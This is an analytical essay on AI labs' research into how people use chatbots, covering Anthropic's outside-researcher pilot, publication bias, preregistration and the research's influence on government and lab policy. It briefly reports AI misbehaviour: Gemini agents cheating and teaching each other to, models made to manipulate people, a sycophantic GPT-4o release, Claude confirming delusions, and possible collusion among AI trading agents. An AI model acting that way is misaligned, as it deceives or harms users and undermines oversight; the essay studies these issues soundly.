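The groups chose their own questions. Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so the tool could answer them, and its lawyers and privacy team checked the final versions. The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work for user privacy, for information that could help people break its rules, for its own confidential information, and for accuracy. They also explicitly allowed the groups to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. After reading the first drafts, Anthropic asked for corrections to how they described the tool, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

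The Stanford group found that people used Claude for more serious work than earlier research had suggested. Over half the conversations involved a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were typical. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People often ran into problems, such as Claude misunderstanding a request, but resolving them frequently improved the result.

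In the Oxford group's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. These are correlations, so cheerful users may make Claude warmer rather than the other way round. The users' pattern of absorption, frustration and enjoyment also closely resembled one from a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

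METR compared how long tasks took in Claude Code with Claude's guess at how long they would have taken without AI. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save more time than older ones. Claude's guesses correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of programmers. This makes the method more believable, but the guesses could still all be too high. The Oxford and METR write-ups were unfinished when Anthropic published its account in August 2026.

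None of the three groups has reported anything very damaging. That doesn't tell us much, since two of the subjects were unlikely to produce a scandal and Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted. That choice is understandable for a pilot, but it leaves open whether a harsh critic of the company would get the same access.

### What the outsiders couldn't check

The researchers saw only categories and totals, not the conversations themselves. They had to trust Anthropic to draw the sample fairly and Claude to judge conversations with Claude. As in Anthropic's own studies of users, the data left out business customers and API traffic and couldn't show what happened to people afterwards.

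Anthropic decided which results to give the researchers. Most of its changes removed or reworded descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards, and it gave the researchers a brief reason each time. It also removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question was badly worded and had produced misleading answers. This suspicion may well be right, since Claude will find a fault in nearly every conversation if the question assumes there is one. But the Oxford group had no way to check, and the released data contain only the results that the groups received.

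The tool's accuracy is also less certain for these studies than for earlier ones. Anthropic's published tests covered what a conversation was about, but not judgements about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which the Oxford study depends on. Anthropic warns that the tool tends to exaggerate problems, for example by labelling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". An error in that direction would hurt the company, which is reassuring about its motives. But because of this tendency, Anthropic can fairly dispute an outsider's alarming figure, and the outsider can't read the conversations to check.

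Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to test the privacy protections by trying to identify users from the released data. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic therefore plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users a category must have, which will also hide more of the rare cases.

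Anthropic hasn't decided how far to expand the programme, because the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time.

### Do the labs publish bad news about themselves?

One way to test for bias is to compare the publications that could hurt a company's business with those that could help it. The table gives examples, not a full count. Most appear elsewhere in the labs' research on users, work and agents. Saunders describes the experiment on junior engineers, Gizmodo gives the figure for time saved at work, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) gives the figure for scientists.

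| Company | Unwelcome finding | Welcome finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude sometimes confirms users' delusions | Only two of 58 business customers said AI had put someone out of work |
| Anthropic | Junior engineers using Claude Code understood their work less and weren't much faster | People who give Claude the most work are the most optimistic about their pay |
| OpenAI | People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier | AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day |
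| OpenAI | A rival's model did best at professional tasks | Scientists think their work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini agents cheated and taught each other how | People preferred an AI mediator's statements to a human's |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini can be made to manipulate people | Talking to a chatbot first can improve a political discussion |

Researchers at all three labs have published findings that were unwelcome to their employers. For OpenAI, this counts against the strongest version of the complaint, that it hides everything negative. But the table doesn't show how many unwelcome findings went unpublished, so a lab that published two out of two would look the same as one that published two out of 20.

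Published research can be misleading when other results are withheld, as happened with antidepressant trials. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues used records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, to identify 74 trials, published and unpublished. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as the FDA had judged them, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 weren't published. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

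Even a careful reader might not detect a company's influence on a paper. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies, although their methods looked no worse by the usual standards. A company can influence the conclusions by choosing what to compare its product with before the study, or what to emphasise afterwards.

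AI labs have less reason than drug companies to bias any one study, because no regulator makes them prove that a chatbot is good for its users before they sell it. But it would be much easier for them to do so undetected, since no regulator has a list of the studies they ran.

The unwelcome findings are also hard to interpret because they can benefit the company. A warning that AI could soon do most office work is frightening, but it also signals to investors that the product is extremely valuable. It can serve a political purpose too. According to eWeek, David Sacks, while advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. Saunders thinks Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad results.

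These suspicions fit findings that a model is dangerously capable better than findings that it is bad for its own users, because dangerous capability can be a selling point. It would be hard to promote Claude with the finding that users regretted sending messages it wrote for them. Findings of the second kind are therefore better evidence that researchers are free to publish, and Anthropic has published more of them than one would expect from a company that cared only about sales. Anthropic may still gain a reputation for honesty by doing so, but the public benefits if the company has to keep publishing bad news to maintain that reputation.

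### Which safeguards would help?

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's question and methods before seeing the results. It would address the drawer problem directly, because everyone could see which registered studies were never published. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit from the treatment. Afterward, 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed too, but the drop is large, and it occurred in trials without a company in charge.

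A lab could register that a usage study exists and what it's about, even if much of this research is too exploratory to start with a hypothesis. Anthropic's pilot came fairly close to this for outsiders, who had to fix their questions before the tool ran on real Claude conversations. The company's own researchers can revise their questions many times over several weeks, which improves the questions but also gives the researchers more chances to settle on a wording that produces an answer they like.

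Outsiders with access to a lab's data can study questions the lab hasn't asked, as long as the data are sound. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had given misinformation researchers left out about half of its American users. The omission may not have been deliberate, but the researchers had used the data for a long time before the error was discovered. Independent auditors should therefore check how a lab draws its samples. A few auditors could do this under strict confidentiality, without releasing any conversations.

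The exact wording of a research contract matters most when a result is embarrassing. OpenAI's call for proposals for its Economic Research Exchange (OpenAI, 2026) offers selected researchers $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. It invites questions on awkward subjects, including job losses and who isn't benefiting from AI. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must share interim findings and publish through an agreed review process that covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

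Anthropic's contracts have no equivalent of that last item. A company that dislikes a true result can nearly always argue that the result needs more context. But Anthropic's right to protect confidential information could also be interpreted broadly. OpenAI describes its terms as preliminary, so the contracts its 14 chosen researchers and teams signed may improve on them. A firm deadline would improve both arrangements by letting the researcher publish if the company hadn't identified a specific problem within, say, 60 days.

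These rights belong to outsiders, and no lab appears to have made a similar public promise to its own staff. A Stanford professor may therefore have a clearer right to publish embarrassing findings about Claude than an Anthropic employee does.

Independent funding removes the worry that researchers will go easy on a company that pays them. The worry is growing because labs are hiring prominent economists, with total pay of up to $925,000 for senior researchers, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told an interviewer he hoped the companies didn't want economists only to promote their views.

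Outside researchers need more than money, however. In December 2025, OpenAI announced up to $2 million in grants for research on AI safety and well-being. Matias and Epps (2025) called this "grantwashing", meaning that a company pays a small sum for research that can't succeed because the company withholds the necessary information. Researchers with independent funding would also lack that information.

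Meta's 2020 election project suggests that even several safeguards together have limits. Academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans during the campaign. They preregistered their studies, took no money from Meta, and had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and what they could do with it.

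Employees are also protected by their ability to leave. 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), citing Axios, reports that leading AI researchers are so scarce that they have pushed OpenAI towards working with lawmakers on regulation. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information. The researchers with this power are mostly those who build the models. A lab that lost its best model-builders would fall behind within months, whereas Cunningham's departure mainly brought OpenAI some bad publicity. He went to METR, which soon afterwards got access to Anthropic's usage data.

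## Has the research changed what governments and the labs do?

A lab can publish an unwelcome finding without anybody acting on it. To judge how much the research has mattered, it helps to grade its influence in four steps:

1. A document cites the work, perhaps only in a footnote.
2. An official body uses the lab's data, for example by reporting a figure from them.
3. An official body adopts the lab's method to produce its own figures, tests or rules.
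4. A decision changes because of the work.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish because most decisions have several causes. The best evidence is a decision-maker naming the research as a reason. Timing also helps, since a study can't have caused an earlier decision. The same scale works inside a company, with the people who approve its models for release in place of the official body.

### One figure in the President's report

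The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, takes one finding from Anthropic's usage data, that Israel and Singapore have the highest Claude use per head. Its estimate that the United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT traffic comes from the web analytics company Similarweb rather than from OpenAI. Its figures on how many firms and workers use AI come mostly from surveys.

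The chapter then describes the administration's policies, which include tax breaks for investment, faster permits for data centres and more energy production. That part uses none of the labs' records of how people use AI. A government that had never seen the Economic Index could have adopted the same policies, so there is no sign of step four.

But the labs have more influence on the chapter than its citations suggest. Its evidence on jobs contrasts the Stanford payroll study with one led by Martha Gimbel of Yale, which found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment. Both studies used OpenAI's exposure scores and Anthropic's usage data. The chapter's lowest estimate of AI's effect on GDP, by Daron Acemoglu, also depends on OpenAI's scores. A mistake in those scores could affect three results that look independent, and the chapter doesn't give the sources of the studies' measures.

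The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), an earlier version of much of the chapter, mentions Microsoft's measure of AI use as one of several ways to rank countries, along with indices from Stanford and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It then makes its own comparison, so Microsoft's measure reaches only step one.

### The central bank prefers surveys

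A governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has also cited the labs' research. In his speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Barr (2025) mentions *GPTs are GPTs* in two footnotes. One lists it among papers on whether generative AI will transform the whole economy, as electricity did. The other cites it as one of four examples of how to measure exposure. Barr suggests updating such measures as AI improves, and also wants to track business adoption, job adverts and employment in each occupation.

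Barr also quotes the economist Anton Korinek on the prospect of AI doing all mental work. Korinek was an academic at the time and did not join the Anthropic Institute until the following year, so the quotation is not evidence of a lab's influence.

The Federal Reserve (2026) used three surveys to track AI adoption among people and businesses: a Census Bureau survey of firms, an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, and a survey of individuals. Surveys include firms that don't use AI, which a lab's records leave out. But the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and it began asking whether they used it in any business function. A rise across that date could be partly due to the new wording.

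*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another note by Fed staff, collects public indicators of AI's cost, adoption and effects on work. A lab's index is useful as such an indicator only if the company keeps publishing it in a consistent form, and Anthropic has changed its methods several times.

None of this seems to have affected interest rates. Cook (2026), a Fed governor, said in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that she favoured holding rates steady because she saw risks of both higher inflation and higher unemployment. She considers AI a possible threat to jobs. Her evidence so far includes a Fed survey in which most small businesses said AI hadn't changed their labour costs.

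Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that results can depend on which measure a researcher picks, so officials have good reason to be cautious about any single one. A year of Claude conversations, for example, would be weak grounds for a central bank to change interest rates.

### Who counts the jobs?

In November 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The vacancy figures would be especially useful because the payroll data suggest that reduced hiring matters more than layoffs.

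The bill would collect new data instead of using the labs' data. When Hawley announced it, he said experts thought AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the same forecast in an interview that May. On this evidence, his prediction influenced the debate more than anything Anthropic's economists had measured, but a prediction in an interview doesn't count as research on the scale.

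Outside the United States, the IMF, the OECD and the British government have estimated which jobs AI could affect. The table shows where each got its measure of exposure.

| Body | Estimate | Source of the measure | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide | Mainly work by the academics Felten, Raj and Seamans | None |
| OECD, 2024 | About a quarter of workers in its member countries are exposed to generative AI | OpenAI's task scores | 3 |
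| UK Department for Education, 2023 | Professional jobs, especially in finance and business, are among the most exposed | The same academics' work | None |

The OECD's estimate is the clearest case of an official body adopting a lab's method. It counts a worker as exposed if generative AI could at least halve the time needed for 20% or more of their tasks. The OECD took the halving test from OpenAI and applied it to countries and regions that OpenAI hadn't studied. The results depend heavily on the choice of cut-off, as they did in OpenAI's original paper.

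The other two rows show that governments can measure exposure at least roughly without a lab's help, but they can't see what people ask a chatbot to do. In February 2025, the British government signed an agreement under which Anthropic would share insights from its Economic Index to help the country adapt its workforce. That could lead to step two or beyond, but the government doesn't appear to have credited the Index for any decision on jobs or training so far.

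### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

Research on agents and on harm to users reaches governments mainly through expert reports, codes and standards. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which is backed by more than 30 governments, repeats OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania. No government could have produced that figure itself. Independent experts wrote the report, and lab staff were among those who commented on drafts.

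The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agenda for AI safety research that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including two from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. The steering committee has nobody from those three companies, but it includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped found.

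The first edition, from 2025, had three main areas: assessing risk, building safe systems, and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents suggests that prevention alone isn't enough. Several of its priorities match gaps that lab researchers have described:

- tests that attack several agents working together
- ways to identify agents and trace their actions
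- monitoring of groups of agents after release, to catch coordinated misuse
- better measures of whether chatbots reinforce users' harmful beliefs
- real-world trials of effects on mental health, with a gradual release as in clinical trials

The last item closely resembles the staged releases that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023, but this doesn't show that their proposal influenced it, because anyone who knows how drug trials work could have had the same idea. Traceable identity for agents appears in both DeepMind's proposed market rules and the Consensus, but it is also common practice in computer security, so this overlap doesn't show influence either.

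A companion report on AI agents comes closer to adopting the labs' methods. Its ten principles, which include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, draw on what leading developers say they do. That is roughly step three for the safety of single agents. One of the principles is "multi-agent stability", but the report lists multi-agent systems among the areas of ongoing research, so it had less to adopt there.

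The Consensus also says it is not a policy document, so nobody has to follow it. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. If that is right, more research on agents won't help much until the labs have those incentives.

### From a taxonomy to a rule

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists DeepMind's three-layer framework for sociotechnical evaluation among the references in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. The citation is a first step, but the guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for evidence on how to secure AI agents. Its request focused mainly on threats such as attackers taking control of an agent, and much less on agents colluding on prices.

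The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has more force. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Signatories must assess four kinds of large-scale risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When they look for such risks, they should consider whether a model tends to collude, conflict or fail to coordinate with other AI systems.

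Those are the same three failures as in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which had eight authors from DeepMind and Anthropic and came out five months before the code. If the drafters took them from the paper, this would be the strongest case of multi-agent research reaching a regulator. But the shared wording doesn't prove that they did, and researchers were already using all three terms. Independent experts led the drafting, and the companies commented during the process.

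The code also leaves a lot to the companies. Signatories must consider the risk of manipulation, but each one defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

Cook's speech suggests that officials can also take up multi-agent risk without the labs. She warns that AI trading systems might learn to collude, a concern she attributes to policymakers and academics. She also describes an experiment by two Fed economists on whether AI agents follow the crowd when they invest. The agents made more rational decisions than people did, which could mean fewer bubbles. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was simplified, and agents that don't copy each other may still make the same trade if they run on the same model.

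### Two labs, two decisions about manipulation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework determines which dangerous abilities the company tracks before it releases a model. The first version, from 2023, covered persuasion as well as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act on its own. GPT-4o was rated "medium" overall only because of its persuasion score, and a "high" rating would have blocked its release.

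In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It said it would manage the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The new version tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes much of what societal-impact research covers. For example, if people slowly lose confidence in their own judgement, the harm isn't immediate, and nobody can say in advance whether it could be undone.

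Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that someone could use to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said this built on its research into how AI manipulates people, so by its own account research changed the framework, which is step four. The effect on products is much less clear. DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold, and it doesn't appear to have held back any model because of the threshold.

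Research may not have been the only reason for the threshold either. Google had signed the EU code a few weeks earlier, which required it to assess manipulation. DeepMind's large manipulation experiment came out the following year, so its published results can't have prompted the threshold. It seems more likely that the company needed such an experiment to test its models against the new threshold.

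OpenAI and DeepMind knew about much the same published evidence and reached different decisions, so the evidence didn't settle the question. OpenAI could point to its own finding that the effect on political opinions had almost disappeared after a week, but DeepMind could reply that a week is long enough to affect a vote or an investment. OpenAI also signed the EU code, so it still has to assess manipulation for models it offers in Europe, whatever its own framework tracks.

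### When the research didn't reach the release team

OpenAI has openly described a case in which its research didn't influence a release. In March 2025, it published a study with MIT of emotional use of ChatGPT. The next month it updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained afterwards that its research on emotional reliance hadn't yet become part of its release process. It also had no specific test for flattery before the launch, and it promised to add one.

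In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models. That is a step-four change, and the earlier study had shown that such reliance could be measured. But by then the company had been embarrassed over GPT-4o and sued by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The study alone had not led OpenAI to include such a test in its release process in April. Probably the research made the test possible and public pressure led OpenAI to adopt it.

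Anthropic has made smaller changes that are easier to trace to research. When it published its study of emotional conversations, it announced that it was working with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people in distress. It later added a banner that directs some of those users to helplines. The principle on disability rights, one of many in Claude 3's constitution, is an even clearer case because Anthropic said it came from the project in which the public proposed a constitution.

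The near absence of multi-agent tests from system cards suggests that research on groups of agents has had the least visible effect on the labs' own products. In the clearest step-four case, *Distributional AGI Safety* helped inspire the call for outside research that DeepMind co-funded. No public evidence shows that a lab has delayed or redesigned a model because of a published experiment on how its agents behave together.

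### Evidence, or influence over the rules?

One can see the labs' research as a public service. Anthropic says its institute has information that only the builders of frontier AI have, and promises to report candidly on what it learns. Only OpenAI had the figures it published on users in distress. Without them, governments would have had to rely on news stories and lawsuits.

Another view is that companies that supply the evidence also shape the rules they will have to follow. They decide what to measure, and the dispute over OpenAI's economists suggests they may also decide what to leave out. Anthropic announced its institute together with an expansion of its Public Policy team and plans for its first office in Washington. That team's priorities include export controls and infrastructure investment, in which the company has a commercial interest. Keeping the institute separate from the policy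 team reduces the conflict of interest, but lawmakers who hear from both may not distinguish between them.

A measure can also favour a company without anybody intending it. Anthropic's economists have combined OpenAI's exposure scores with data on what people ask Claude to do. They report that the combined measure predicts the US government's employment projections, while OpenAI's scores alone don't. But it also makes an occupation's score depend partly on whether its workers use Claude. If a labour department used the measure to decide who gets retraining, workers in jobs where Claude was unpopular might lose out.

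How officials and the labs behave would help tell the two views apart. If the labs mainly supply evidence, one would expect officials to use their unflattering findings as readily as the flattering ones, and to be able to check the most important figures. One would also expect the labs to support a legal duty to keep publishing, even when the results favour rules that would cost them money. If the labs mainly set the terms, one would expect official thresholds to match the companies' own, and the companies to resist independent access to their data.

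On jobs, the first view fits better. The White House used a single figure about Claude, the Fed relied on surveys, and the IMF had an academic measure, so officials would still have evidence if they lost the labs' data. The OECD adopted OpenAI's method, but OpenAI had published it in enough detail for anyone to check or replace it.

The second view is more worrying for manipulation and emotional reliance, because the same company holds the conversations, designs the test, chooses the threshold and reports whether its model passed. The EU's AI Office can ask questions, but it has no comparable data of its own. A regulator could change this by setting its own threshold or having someone else run the test. No government seems to have used a lab's findings from this research to impose a rule that the lab opposed, and it would also be informative if one did.
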